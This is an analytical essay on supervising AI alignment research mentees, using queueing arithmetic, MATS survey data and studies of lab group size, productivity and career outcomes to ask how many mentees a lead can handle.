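Waiting time rises sharply as the lead's hours fill up. Suppose each mentee takes one hour a week and the lead has seven hours. With three mentees, the average wait is the time it takes to answer 0.75 questions. It rises to 1.3 questions with four mentees, 2.5 with five and six with six, and with seven the queue keeps growing. In working days, going from five mentees to six raises the average wait from 0.9 to 2.1. All six wait longer, including the five who were doing fine before, so a lead who checks only for a free hour for the sixth mentee will overlook most of the added delay.

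It therefore makes sense for leads to plan to use only part of their available time, perhaps 80%. With H = 8 and g = 1, the limits of 7, 3.5 and 2.3 mentees then become 5.6, 2.8 and 1.9. The 80% is a matter of judgement, because waits get longer as the lead uses more of that time, but never suddenly become unacceptable. Several MATS streams in 2026 promised replies within one or two days. In this example, waits average one to two working days when the lead uses roughly 74% to 85% of the available time.

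Real supervision is less random than the model in some respects. If every question took the same time to answer, the waits would be half as long. Mentees who are waiting also tend to hold back further questions, which keeps the queue from growing without limit. Deadlines, however, make waits longer. When four mentees are finishing papers for the same conference, they all need comments in the same week, so a lead who has spare time on average has none that week.

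A mentee who can only ask questions at a fixed weekly meeting waits 2.5 working days on average, however busy the lead is. This is slower than messaging a lead who has time to spare, but faster than messaging one who is 90% busy. The meeting also guarantees each mentee some time even if another mentee has a crisis. A lead with many mentees should probably keep the individual meetings and cut back on unscheduled help, while a lead with two mentees can keep the unscheduled help and cut back on meetings.

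The harm from a wait depends on what the mentee does in the meantime. A mentee with two experiments to run can switch to the other one, and one who has to think alone for a day may solve the problem and learn from it. The worst case is a mentee who keeps working in the wrong direction, because the lead then has to deal with the original mistake and everything built on it. The next meeting takes longer, m rises and the other mentees wait longer too. According to the Nature editorial, short, regular check-ins save supervisors time because they catch problems while they are still small. This is an opinion that the survey did not test, but it fits the arithmetic. For a busy lead, 20 minutes with each mentee twice a week may well be better than 40 minutes once.

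### What the hours cost the lead

H is partly a choice, because leads can spend more hours mentoring by doing less of their own research. In MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, nearly every mentor said they would have done this to take on one more scholar. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of an hour of each person's time.

Mentoring one scholar seems to take little time. At two hours a week for ten weeks, a mentor spends 20 hours, or half a working week, and the scholar works about 400, which is about 20 hours for each of the mentor's. If output were all that mattered, a lead should choose their own research over mentoring only if an hour of it were worth more than 20 hours of a mentee's work.

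MATS's survey gives a rough estimate of what these hours are worth. It asked mentors and scholars how large a grant they would have accepted in place of their meetings with research managers, and how many productive hours those meetings had gained them. Dividing the grant by the hours gained, MATS found that mentors valued an hour of their time at $690 on average and scholars valued theirs at $160. The ratio is about 4.3, well below 20, so by this measure mentoring is a good use of a lead's time. The advantage shrinks as m grows. At ten hours per mentee, as in the full-time Stanford post, each mentor hour goes with only four student hours, which is below 4.3, so the advantage disappears.

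The dollar figures are shaky because only about 15 mentors named a grant, and the hourly values come only from those who said they had gained time. The meetings also had benefits besides saving time, so the division makes an hour look more valuable than it is. The exchange may also be less favourable than 20 to one. Leads spend time choosing mentees and getting them started, which weekly hours leave out. A scholar's 400 hours also aren't all due to the mentor, as 24% of the cohort said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own. For those scholars, the mentor contributes only the benefit of good supervision over none.

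Even so, the calculation shows that the lead's time is a large part of what a fellowship costs. At $690 an hour, 20 hours come to $13,800, more than the $12,000 a scholar received for ten weeks at MATS's rate of $30 an hour. A programme's budget includes the stipend, but the mentor's hours usually come out of the time available for research at the mentor's employer.

A lead's own research time is also a reserve for busy weeks. When three mentees need help at once, a lead who normally spends three days a week on research can postpone it to help them, so they hardly notice that the mentoring hours were full. A lead who has given up research to take on more mentees has no such reserve, and should leave a larger share of mentoring hours unplanned, even though the total may be higher.

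## Group size and research output

A lead with time for another mentee still has to consider how much research that person would add. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from university science, where researchers can count the people in a laboratory and the papers it publishes.

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied biology in the United Kingdom. In October 2012 and October 2013 they emailed 2,849 principal investigators (PIs), the heads of academic research groups, and asked how many postdocs, PhD students, technicians and other researchers each had. They analysed the 398 who replied and had spent the previous five years at the same university. This was about 14% of those emailed, though the paper gives 10%. They then looked up the life-science papers each PI had published in those five years.

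The average group had 7.3 people: the PI, 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs and about one technician or other researcher. The smallest was a PI alone and the largest had 31 people. Groups published 22 papers on average over the five years, but one published none and another published 177.

Larger groups published more. Cook and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

papers = a × (group size)^b

The number of papers rose with group size to the power of 0.57, with a standard error of 0.06, so doubling the group multiplies its papers by 2^0.57, or about 1.5. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the group doubled its papers. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation, and PIs with groups of the same size often differed widely in output.

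The average paper had 9.3 authors, so large groups might publish more simply because they take part in more collaborations. But when Cook and colleagues counted only papers with the PI as first or last author, the usual positions for the leader of a biology project, b was almost the same, at 0.56. Larger groups did not publish much better papers either. Doubling the group size was associated with about 9% more citations per paper each year and about a 7% higher journal impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited).

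### Why output per person falls

It is tempting to read the 0.57 as a sign that large groups become inefficient. Cook and colleagues tested this by going back to the plain numbers, without logarithms, and counting everyone in the group except the PI as x. A straight line described the data about as well as any curve they tried:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9x

On this line, each new member adds 1.9 papers, whatever the group's size. The line predicts 10.1 papers for a PI with no group, about as many as five members add. Papers per person fall as the group grows because those 10.1 papers are divided among more people.

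| Members besides the PI | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the PI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 |

The line and the curve give similar results for groups of ordinary size. On the line, a group of four has 15.8 papers and a group of eight has 23.4, again about 1.5 times as many.

If large groups were inefficient, the line should bend downwards. Cook and colleagues added a squared term to let it bend, but the fit hardly improved. They then tried an exponential curve that could flatten or steepen, and the best version was almost straight. These tests could still have missed a moderate bend. The researchers assumed that paper counts follow a Poisson distribution, which would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 for an average of 22, but the actual standard deviation was 18.8. With so much variation between PIs,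 a study of 398 groups cannot detect small changes in slope.

Within those limits, the study found no group size at which total output stops rising. When a PI with three members takes a fourth, papers per person fall from 4.0 to 3.5, but the group's total rises from 15.8 to 17.7, so the lower average is no reason to turn the fourth person away. The count covers all of the PI's papers, so the gain of 1.9 would already reflect any the PI didn't write because of supervising.

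If a group's output rises linearly with its size, L leads who direct M mentees between them would publish 10.1L + 1.9M papers in five years, however the mentees are divided. A hundred leads would publish 1,390 papers with two mentees each and 2,530 with eight each, so four times as many mentees would produce 1.8 times as many papers. These figures come from biology and are not a forecast for alignment, but they show how total output can keep growing while output per person falls.

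Cook and colleagues nevertheless recommend many small groups because of cost. If each member costs a fraction c of what a PI costs, a group with x members costs 1 + cx times as much as a PI alone and publishes 10.1 + 1.9x papers. Papers per pound then rise with group size only if c is below 1.9 ÷ 10.1, or about 19%. Postdocs and PhD students in the UK probably cost more than that, so a funder would get more papers by hiring another PI. This assumes that there are more good PIs to hire. Cook and colleagues accept that recruiting more PIs would lower their average quality, and supervisors are already scarce in alignment. When the number of leads is fixed, the same estimates favour larger groups, as long as the funder thinks 1.9 more papers are worth the cost of another member.

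The line doesn't show who did the work. As a group grows, the PI might contribute less and the members more, and the total could look the same. Cook and colleagues say they can't tell how much PIs contribute in larger groups.

They also counted each group's members on a single day but its papers over five years. A PI who had ten people on the day of the email may have averaged six over the period. Such random errors in group size make a fitted line flatter than the true one, so each member may add somewhat more than 1.9 papers and the PI's fixed contribution may be somewhat less than 10.1.

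### Studies that report a best size

The preprint of *Research groups* (Cook and colleagues, 2015) reported that journal impact factor and citations peaked at a certain group size. *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate*, Grant's news story for The Scientist, gave the ideal as 10 to 15 people and quoted a microbiologist, Mark Pallen, who was not convinced. The published paper no longer reports a peak, and even in the preprint the curves were shallow and explained little of the variation. The preprint also made a stronger claim than the published paper about the number of papers, finding no evidence of diminishing returns for a fixed number of PIs.

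*Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* (Pickett and Savala, 2022) estimated peaks above six, but it measured group size as the average number of authors on a professor's publications. The study examined promotion among 935 assistant professors whom 74 American geography departments hired between 1991 and 2010. Its measure doesn't track how many people a professor supervises, since a professor with 12 students who writes each paper with one of them has a group of two, and a professor with no students who joins ten-author projects has a group of ten.

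The peaks are weak evidence even about numbers of authors. Pickett and Savala fitted a quadratic curve, so if output rises more slowly at higher numbers of authors, the fitted curve will have a peak, even if that peak lies beyond the data. Only 4% to 5% of assistant and associate professors, and 9% to 10% of full professors, averaged six authors or more. Allowing the curve to bend typically explained less than 3% more of the variation. Pickett and Savala conclude that most professors were in the range where output was still rising.

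Funding studies are more relevant to the question because much of a PI's grant money pays for people. Cook and colleagues discuss an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), who found that papers and impact factors rose with a laboratory's NIH funding up to about $750,000 a year and then declined. The NIH later gave extra scrutiny to applications from well-funded laboratories. Cook and colleagues object that Berg offered no statistical test of the decline. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, an analysis of highly successful researchers, found no sign that extra money reduced a PI's output. A PI with 10% more funding published about 3.3% more papers, though the papers' average quality was about 1.1% lower.

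*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) uses "group" to mean everyone a university entered in one subject for the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, a national review that graded research quality. In applied mathematics, these groups averaged 18.9 people and the largest had about 80, so most contained several professors with their own students.

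Kenna and Berche start from the number of pairs of people in a group who can talk to each other, which is N(N − 1) ÷ 2 for a group of N. Each added person can talk to everyone already there, so quality per head rises with N. Past some size, people can't keep up with all their colleagues and the group splits into subgroups, so quality per head levels off or rises more slowly. Kenna and Berche fitted this breakpoint at about 12.5 people in applied mathematics and 25 in physics. They found none in pure mathematics, and in computer science three candidates, near 11, 33 and 49, fitted about equally well. Beyond the breakpoint, each new member still increases the group's total strength, which is its quality per head times its size.

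Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, nevertheless classify this result as an inverted U, in which output rises with size and then falls. Of the 51 studies of scale they reviewed, all published by the end of 2014, only six measured the productivity of individual researchers such as PIs, which is the level that matters for a lead. Two of these found diminishing returns, one found increasing returns, one found constant returns, and two were unclear. None found an inverted U. Of 13 studies of research teams, three found diminishing returns, three increasing returns, three constant returns, and two an inverted U.

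The lowest turning point Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues mention is from a study by Kretschmer, in which diseconomies of scale could begin above 6 to 12 members. They did not grade the studies by quality, so their tally counts weak and strong studies equally. Cook and colleagues thought the statistical support for other reports of an optimal group size was limited.

Studies that report constant returns disagree with Cook and colleagues less than they seem to. Two of them, one by Cohen and one by Seglen and Aksnes, found that papers rise in a straight line with group size, so each new member adds a steady amount, as Cook and colleagues also found. The disagreement is over the fixed part of output, which doesn't depend on group size. It was close to zero in the two studies, so papers per person stayed level. Cook and colleagues suggest that Cohen's samples were too small to detect it.

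Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly counted the authors on each paper rather than the size of a lead's group. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers 1.5 million publications that responded to crises in society. Impact rose with the logarithm of the number of authors, so going from 10 to 20 authors added as much as going from 2 to 4. The gains shrank at different rates in different crises.

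*Synergy, not size* (2025) compares the benefits of a larger team with the costs of organising it. Its model has an optimal team size only in fields where the benefits grow fast enough relative to the costs, such as physics, history and philosophy.

A different measure of output can reverse the result. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) use an index of how far later work builds on a paper instead of the older work behind it. Papers by larger teams score lower, even after they allow for citations, the number of references and the period. When they measured the index over only five years, larger teams could appear to score higher, because small teams' papers may need a decade or more to show their influence. Cook and colleagues also looked back only about five years for papers.

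### Able leads have larger groups

All of these studies compare different leads, and leads with large groups differ in other ways too. An able lead wins more grants and attracts more applicants, and would publish more even with a small group. Suppose one lead would publish 14 papers alone and another would publish six, and each mentee adds one paper to either total. The first lead attracts eight mentees and publishes 22 papers. The second attracts three and publishes nine. Comparing the two gives 13 more papers for five more mentees, or 2.6 per mentee, although each mentee adds only one.

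Research output can also affect group size, because papers bring in money to hire people. *Academic research groups* (2015) calls this "better becomes bigger". Kenna and Berche think this effect is secondary. They argue that if quality mainly drove size, the two should rise together until a group reached the maximum possible score, but in their data the relationship changes well before that. Their argument concerns whole departments, though, and a single lead's group can grow much faster after one successful project.

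*Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) covers 183 research fields in Italy. In 59 of them, staff quality differed by group size, which could explain a link between size and productivity. In the other 124, staff quality was fairly even across group sizes, so it could not explain a difference in productivity.

*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) is the strongest attempt to separate the two. It combined employment records and 1.6 million publications for 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines in the United States. Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they usually publish with their groups, and 1.05 in the other 13. Without the papers they wrote with group members, the averages were 0.74 and 0.78 respectively, so nearly the whole difference came from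 work with the group.

Professors at more prestigious universities published more and had more funded students and postdocs, but the members of their groups each published hardly more than members of groups elsewhere. If ability were the main reason for these groups' higher output, each member should have published more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from having more people, and they expect output to grow in proportion to available labour.

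One study tested whether money for staff changes group size by comparing professors who moved between universities in mid-career. It matched movers on discipline, rank, earlier papers, earlier group size and other characteristics, which left 778 people. Three to four years later, those who had gone to departments with more funded researchers had on average 0.9 (±0.4) more group members than those who had gone to departments with fewer. This is good evidence that leads of similar ability end up with different numbers of people for reasons outside their control. However, the matched comparison didn't measure how much more the larger groups published, so the evidence that more people produce more papers is still correlational.

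Zhang and colleagues also counted someone as a group member only if that person had published with the professor from the same address within three years. This left out students who never published, so a group with many unproductive members would look small and efficient, and the count would not show the kind of loss an overloaded lead would cause.

Selection makes the 1.9 papers per member in Cook and colleagues' line too high, while the one-day count of group members makes it too low. Their data don't show which bias is larger.

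### From biology labs to alignment streams

The 1.9 papers are an average over different kinds of people. Cook and colleagues found that a postdoc added 3.48 papers over five years and a PhD student added 1.53. According to *Bringing the lab back in* (2015), postdocs accounted for most of the publications from MIT's biology laboratories between 1966 and 2000, though students and technicians mattered as much for breakthrough papers. A fellow in an alignment stream is usually closer to a PhD student than to a postdoc, so 1.53 papers over five years, or about one every three years, is the better starting figure.

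A third of the members in the average British group were postdocs, who can supervise students themselves. A PI with six members therefore does not have to direct six beginners alone, and the linear relationship between group size and output partly reflects the postdocs' help. An alignment lead who takes six fellows and no postdocs has a harder job than a biologist with a group of the same size.

In alignment, the fixed part may also shrink as the group grows. Biology PIs do much of their research through their groups, whereas many alignment leads still run their own experiments and write their own papers. If a lead gives up more of this work with each mentee, as most MATS mentors expected to, the gain per mentee will be smaller than in biology.

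Publication counts are also a poor measure of how much a mentee has learned, since a student who made one figure for someone else's paper and a student who designed a whole project each appear on one publication. They also don't show what happens to group members afterwards. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* reports that members of large groups leave more often. A training programme could therefore produce more papers with larger streams but train people less well.

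The straight line seems to conflict with the queueing arithmetic, in which delays rise steeply as a lead's hours fill up. Both can be right, because PIs choose how many people to take. Suppose one PI can direct four people well and another can direct twelve, and each stops recruiting at that point. A survey will find two groups working well, and the line through them will show no decline. It would decline only if someone gave the first PI eight more people, which rarely happens. Cook and colleagues' data therefore suggest that groups can grow to the sizes PIs choose without losing efficiency, but they cannot show what would happen to a lead who took on more people than they would have chosen.

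A fellowship could measure what an extra scholar adds to a stream's output by assigning some places at random. MATS placed scholars where they seemed most valuable, so its records mix the effect of an extra scholar with whatever made a stream seem a good place for one. If MATS had instead drawn lots for the last few places among mentors still below their caps, the streams that got an extra scholar would otherwise have differed from the rest only by chance, and comparing their later papers would show what the extra scholar added. With only about 20 mentors, and output as uneven as it was among the British PIs, a clear answer would take many cohorts.

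## Group size and what becomes of the mentees

The largest collections of data on group members' later careers come from academic family trees, which record who trained whom.

In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) linked the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers enter scientists' mentors, students and postdocs, to a database of publications. This gave them 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience and about 9.2 million papers. They followed mentees who finished their training between 1900 and 1995, so that each had at least 25 years to build a career.

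For each mentee, the researchers counted how many people the same mentor had trained within five years either side of the mentee's graduation. They then ranked mentees who graduated in the same year by this count, and classed the top quarter as coming from "big" groups and the bottom quarter as coming from "small" ones. Ranking within each year keeps the comparison fair, because groups grew over the century, but it also means the cut-offs change from year to year. The main text doesn't give the cut-offs as numbers of people.

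A mentee "survived" if they trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduating. Mentees from big groups survived less often than those from small groups. The gap appeared in the 1940s in chemistry and in the 1950s in physics and neuroscience, and by the 1990s the survival rate for big groups was 30% to 40% lower. Physics World gives the 1990 rates for physics as 61% for small groups and 33% for big ones. That gap is 28 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms, so the 30% to 40% is probably in percentage points. When Xing and colleagues randomly reassigned mentees to mentors while keeping group sizes the same, the differences disappeared.

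Among the mentees who did not drop out, however, those from big groups went on to have more mentees of their own and more citations a year than those from small groups. When the dropouts are included, mentees from small groups did better on both measures, except in chemistry, where those from big groups still had more mentees.

Whether a big or small group is better for a mentee therefore depends on what the mentee wants. Among chemists and physicists who graduated between 1990 and 1995, people from big and small groups were equally likely to train at least five mentees. Those from small groups were more likely to train one or two, and those from big groups were more likely to train ten. In neuroscience, people from small groups had slightly better odds of training any given number of mentees. Survivors from big groups were over-represented among the most-cited scientists, but by the early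 1990s their over-representation had fallen from 35% to 16% in chemistry and from 38% to 18% in physics.

A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), it uses data on more than 1.5 million researchers and again finds that mentees from larger groups are less likely to stay in academia, but that those who stay perform better academically.

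### What "survival" and "group size" count

Mentees who don't "survive" haven't necessarily failed. A physicist who spends thirty years running research at a company counts as a dropout unless someone has recorded a trainee under their name, and so does a university lecturer who publishes steadily but never supervises. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing ten years after graduation. This definition counts the lecturer as a survivor but can still miss the physicist, since many people in industry stop publishing.

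The definition would work especially badly in alignment. A fellow who joins an AI company's safety team has met the goal of most fellowships, but would count as a dropout until they supervised somebody. The definition could also distort the comparison between big and small groups. If the largest chemistry groups work on problems that companies pay for, more of their members will leave for industry, and their lower survival rate will partly reflect good job offers.

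The count of group members is easy to misread too. It covers about ten years of graduates, and most of them were not in the group at the same time. To estimate how many were, multiply the number of people who finish each year by the number of years each one stays:

mentees at one time = (ten-year count ÷ 10) × years of training

A mentor who trains 10 people over ten years has an average of one finishing each year. If training takes five years, the group has about five mentees at any time.

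| Ten-year count | Three years of training | Four years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

The shorter columns apply to postdocs, whom the Academic Family Tree also includes. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average time spent as a postdoc in the life sciences rose from less than three years in 1970 to 4.1 years in 2015. A group with both students and postdocs falls somewhere between the columns. The counts are probably also too low, because volunteers don't enter everyone.

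The average British biology group in Cook and colleagues' survey had about five students and postdocs at once, so an alignment stream of five is comparable in size to an ordinary university group at any one time. Over ten years, about 10 people would pass through the average biology group if they all stayed five years, and about 17 if they all stayed three.

Ten-year counts are useless for comparing fellowships with universities because they don't show how many people a lead directs at once. Suppose a lead takes three fellows for ten weeks, twice a year, and none stay on. After ten years the count is 60, but the lead never had more than three at a time. Neel Nanda's total of about 60 scholars would mislead in the same way.

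### Thin attention or a harder filter

Xing and colleagues think their results arise because a mentor with many mentees has less time for each, so more of them leave academia. Another explanation is that big groups take in many people, let them compete and keep the best, or that they attract people who never planned to stay in academia.

Selective dropout could produce the reversal among survivors even if big groups taught their members nothing extra. Suppose 100 mentees, equally able on average, join each kind of group and survive at the 1990 physics rates. Suppose also that 15 in each would become highly cited wherever they trained, and that these 15 are the last to leave. They would make up 25% of the 61 survivors from small groups and 45% of the 33 survivors from big groups, so big groups would look almost twice as good at producing leading scientists even though both kinds produced the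 same number.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation in chemistry and physics, though. Removing people can raise the average of those who remain, but it can't increase the number of entrants who do very well. Yet in these two fields, mentees from big groups were more likely to train large numbers of people, even with dropouts included. Big groups must therefore have had better entrants, given them an advantage, or worked in areas where everyone runs a big group. Xing and colleagues suggest something close to the last explanation for chemistry, where experiments need many people.

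To make the comparison fairer, they used coarsened exact matching to pair mentees from big groups with mentees from small groups who had similar records. Requiring identical records would leave almost no pairs, so they sorted each characteristic into broad bands and matched people who were in the same band on every one. They discarded anyone without a match. The characteristics included the mentor's publications, citations and career stage, and the mentee's own papers, citations and co-authors in the first five years. They then ran regressions on the matched data.

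Coming from a big group was still the strongest predictor of leaving. Mentees whose mentors published more each year were also more likely to leave, which fits the idea that busy mentors have less time for their mentees.

The matching makes it unlikely that the gap comes only from big-group mentors being more famous or further on in their careers. Unmeasured differences could still contribute, since the matched characteristics don't include the mentee's ability on arrival, career goals, university or subfield. Matching on a mentee's early papers is also a problem because those papers partly result from the training. If a crowded group made its members publish less in their first years, comparing only people with equal early records would hide some of the harm.

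The number of papers a mentee wrote with the mentor is a better indicator of how much attention the mentee got. In big groups, mentees who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Xing and colleagues read this as a sign that small-group mentors share their time fairly evenly, while in big groups some mentees get a lot and others very little.

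Co-authored papers are only a rough measure of attention, however, and mentors may write more with the mentees who are doing best. A mentor with twelve students has more reason to choose among them than a mentor with two. In that case, co-authorship would reflect who the mentor thought was promising, and the mentor's attention would be part of the selection. The practical lesson for a lead is similar either way. In a large group, average hours per mentee can look acceptable while several people get almost none, and those are the people to check on.

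Credit may matter as well as attention. Research Professional News reported on a study that linked growing team sizes to worse outcomes for early-career researchers. Its article quotes the biologist William Martin, who argues that papers with many authors dilute each author's contribution. The study concerns the teams behind papers, though, and a lead can have a large group in which everyone writes alone. Mentees who share a project do face diluted credit, both with their lead and with future employers.

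### Other studies of supervisors and their students

A second genealogy study seems to contradict Xing and colleagues. Liénard and colleagues used the same website and also counted someone as continuing in academia if they had trained at least one person. They analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience, with both a doctoral and a postdoctoral supervisor. The odds that a mentee would continue were 8.9% higher for each additional person per decade that their postdoctoral supervisor trained. About 40% of these researchers trained someone, so one more trainee per decade would raise the chance from 40% to about 42%. Mentees whose doctoral supervisors trained more people also did better.

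The two results can both be true because Liénard and colleagues studied only people who went on to a postdoc. If large groups lose most of their members after the doctorate, those who remain will be a select group. Xing and colleagues also counted the people around a particular mentee, while Liénard and colleagues used the mentor's average rate over a career, which is closer to a measure of the mentor's success. The second study therefore supports the view that a popular mentor is a safe choice mainly for people who are already likely to stay.

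In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used data from the Mathematics Genealogy Project on 7,259 mathematicians who received their doctorates between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many students each one trained over a career, which they call fecundity. Mathematicians with more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had far more students than others.

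They wanted to know whether students of prolific mentors became prolific too. To find out what chance alone would produce, they created 1,000 random versions of the family tree, in which everyone kept their graduation date and number of students but students were swapped between mentors. In the real tree,

- students of mentors who trained fewer than three people had 37% more students of their own than expected;
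- students whom mentors with ten or more trained in the first third of their careers had 29% more;
- students whom those same prolific mentors trained in the last third had 31% fewer.

The comparison is between early and late students of the same prolific mentors, so a mentor's fixed talent can't explain why the later students did worse. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that these mentors may have put less and less effort into each student as their careers went on. They also suggest that ambitious students may have sought these mentors out early, while less ambitious ones came later. Xing and colleagues' results have the same two possible explanations, and neither study can separate them.

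Ten students over a career is a light load compared with a stream of mentees. If a mathematician supervised for 30 years and each student took four years, ten students would mean an average of 1.3 at a time. Even the prolific mentors in this study may seldom have had more than a few students at once, so the results can't show what happens with eight. The study also covers people who graduated before 1961, in a field where students mostly work alone.

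The best data on how many students a supervisor has at one time come from France. In *What Makes a Productive Ph.D. Student?*, Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin studied 77,143 students who received STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2014. They counted the other students who shared each student's supervisor in each year of training, then averaged the yearly counts. The average student had 1.76 such peers, and a student of one physicist had 30.

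Students published an average of 2.37 papers by the year after their defence. Each additional peer was associated with 0.12 fewer papers, 0.39 fewer co-authors and slightly fewer citations per paper. Students with one peer did no worse than those with none, and their papers each received about 0.2 more citations a year. The number of papers fell with additional peers in engineering, mathematics, physics and the life sciences.

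If only the number of peers changed, the average student would publish about 2.3 papers in a group of three, 2.1 in a group of five and 1.7 in a group of eight. The group totals would be 7.0, 10.5 and 13.9. Adding the eighth student is associated with a loss of 0.12 papers for each of the other seven, which offsets nearly half of the newcomer's 1.7 papers and leaves the group a gain of only 0.9. A supervisor who looks at the total still sees it rise, even though each student publishes less. Some of these papers will be joint ones that are counted twice, and the figures for large groups are extrapolated because few French supervisors had groups of eight.

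Corsini and colleagues compared students whose supervisors had similar publication records, and controlled for the quality of the department. To check whether student ability explained the results, they also controlled for participation in a selective mathematics contest at school. This hardly changed the estimates, but the check is weak because few doctoral students have entered such a contest. Supervisors who take many students may be less selective, in which case students in large groups would publish less even if they got plenty of attention.

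Other findings also suggest that the supervisor's time matters. Students whose supervisors held a European grant published 0.19 fewer papers, which Corsini and colleagues suggest may be because the grant took time to manage. Students also published slightly less when their supervisors had trained more students before, by about 0.18 papers for every ten former students. Corsini and colleagues had expected experience to help, and think supervisors may be more supportive with their first few students.

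None of these studies found a group size at which outcomes suddenly worsen, so they don't give programmes a firm upper limit on mentees per lead. In France, students publish about 10% fewer papers on average when a group grows from three to five. This effect is modest, but it is present from the second peer onwards. The strongest finding in this research is that large groups harm some mentees more than others, and that those who are harmed tend to drop out of the records of the group's success.

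### What alumni of an alignment programme report

No one has published a study of how alignment mentees' careers vary with the size of their group. The nearest evidence is a 2024 MATS survey about the careers of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Only 72 people, or 46%, replied.

Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. These figures measure staying in the field better than having mentees does, since they include people at companies and people with no one to supervise. But alumni who left alignment may have been less likely to reply. The 72 respondents imply about 157 alumni in total, and about 56 of the respondents were still in the field. The true share would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left, and 90% if they had all stayed. It is very likely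 between these extremes, but the survey doesn't show where.

Mentorship was "the most valuable part of MATS" or a significant part of its value for 72% of respondents. According to MATS, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. Those who provided the most value had more time and experience, and several were safety researchers at large AI companies.

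The survey thus supports attention as an explanation, but it provides no direct evidence on group size. A mentor whose job is mostly mentoring can have plenty of time for six scholars, more than a busy mentor has for one. MATS gives no numbers for this finding, which rests on former scholars' opinions, some given more than two years after the programme. Alumni who got little from a mentor may also blame the mentor's lack of time because that is the politest explanation.

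The result from MATS alumni on mentors' experience seems to conflict with the French data. Both could be right if leads learn a good deal from their first few mentees and little from later ones, since many MATS mentors were new to the job, while the average French supervisor had already seen three students through. Another possible explanation is that very experienced supervisors are better at the work but have more other duties. For a programme, the MATS result is more relevant, and it strengthens the case for starting new leads with small groups, whatever their research record.

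MATS could test the effect of group size with little extra work. It said in 2024 that it was separately researching where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information, which would avoid the problem of people not answering surveys. It also knows how many fellows were in each stream. If it compared 150 fellows from its larger streams with 150 from its smaller ones, and about 78% of fellows stayed in the field, it could detect a gap of roughly ten percentage points, and a difference as large as the one in physics would be obvious. MATS didn't place fellows at random, but it could use its selection scores to match them on how strong they looked before they arrived, which neither the genealogy studies nor the French study could do.

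## Unclear research direction and how independent the mentees are

Two equally able mentees can need very different amounts of a lead's time if only one has a settled question. A mentee who repeats a published experiment on a newer model already knows what to measure. A mentee who wants to learn whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unmonitored has to decide how to create that impression, which behaviours to measure and how large a difference matters. A poor choice can go unnoticed for weeks, so the lead has to help with these decisions.

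Once the work has started, the lead has to keep judging what counts as progress, when the mentee should change approach and when to drop the question. Negative results make this hard, because the idea may be wrong or the mentee may have made a mistake.

Suppose the lead gives an idea a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, a correctly built experiment shows the effect nine times out of ten. A faulty experiment shows nothing, and so does any experiment on a wrong idea. Let c be the chance that the mentee built the experiment correctly. After a negative result, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the idea is right as

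(1 − 0.9c) ÷ (2 − 0.9c)

For a strong mentee with c = 95%, the chance that the idea works falls from 50% to 13%, and the lead can reasonably drop it. For a beginner with c = 60%, the chance falls only to 32%, so someone has to check the beginner's code before deciding whether to stop.

Deciding whether to stop a project also means comparing it with something else the mentee could do. Say six weeks of a fellowship remain, and the current project has a 20% chance of producing a useful result in that time. A new question would take two weeks to set up but would then have a 35% chance in the four weeks left. The mentee should switch, however many weeks have already gone into the old project. But both percentages are guesses that depend on research taste, and a mentee who has spent a month on a project is likely to be too hopeful about it.

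A lead can't make these decisions for several unrelated projects at once, because the lead learns nothing about one mentee's code by finding a bug in another's. If the mentees share code, one check can cover all of them. When a shared experiment reproduces a known result, c rises for everyone who uses that experiment, and their negative results become more informative.

### How many mentees each kind of direction allows

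The earlier formula for a lead's hours used one figure for all the time a mentee takes. The effect of direction is easier to see if we split that figure into the hour or so each mentee needs for technical help and review, and the time the lead spends deciding where the work should go. Mentees who work on the same question can share the second part.

The table assumes that each mentee needs one hour of technical help a week. A mentee with a separate question also needs an hour of direction, and one who is still looking for a question needs two hours of direction. Mentees on the same agenda share one hour of direction, plus 15 minutes each for decisions about their own variant. As before, the lead holds a one-hour group meeting and plans to use 80% of the remaining time.

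| What the mentees are doing | Mentees, with 8 hours a week for mentoring | Mentees, with 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running variants within one agenda | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Each working on their own question | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Still looking for a question | 1.9 | 4.0 |

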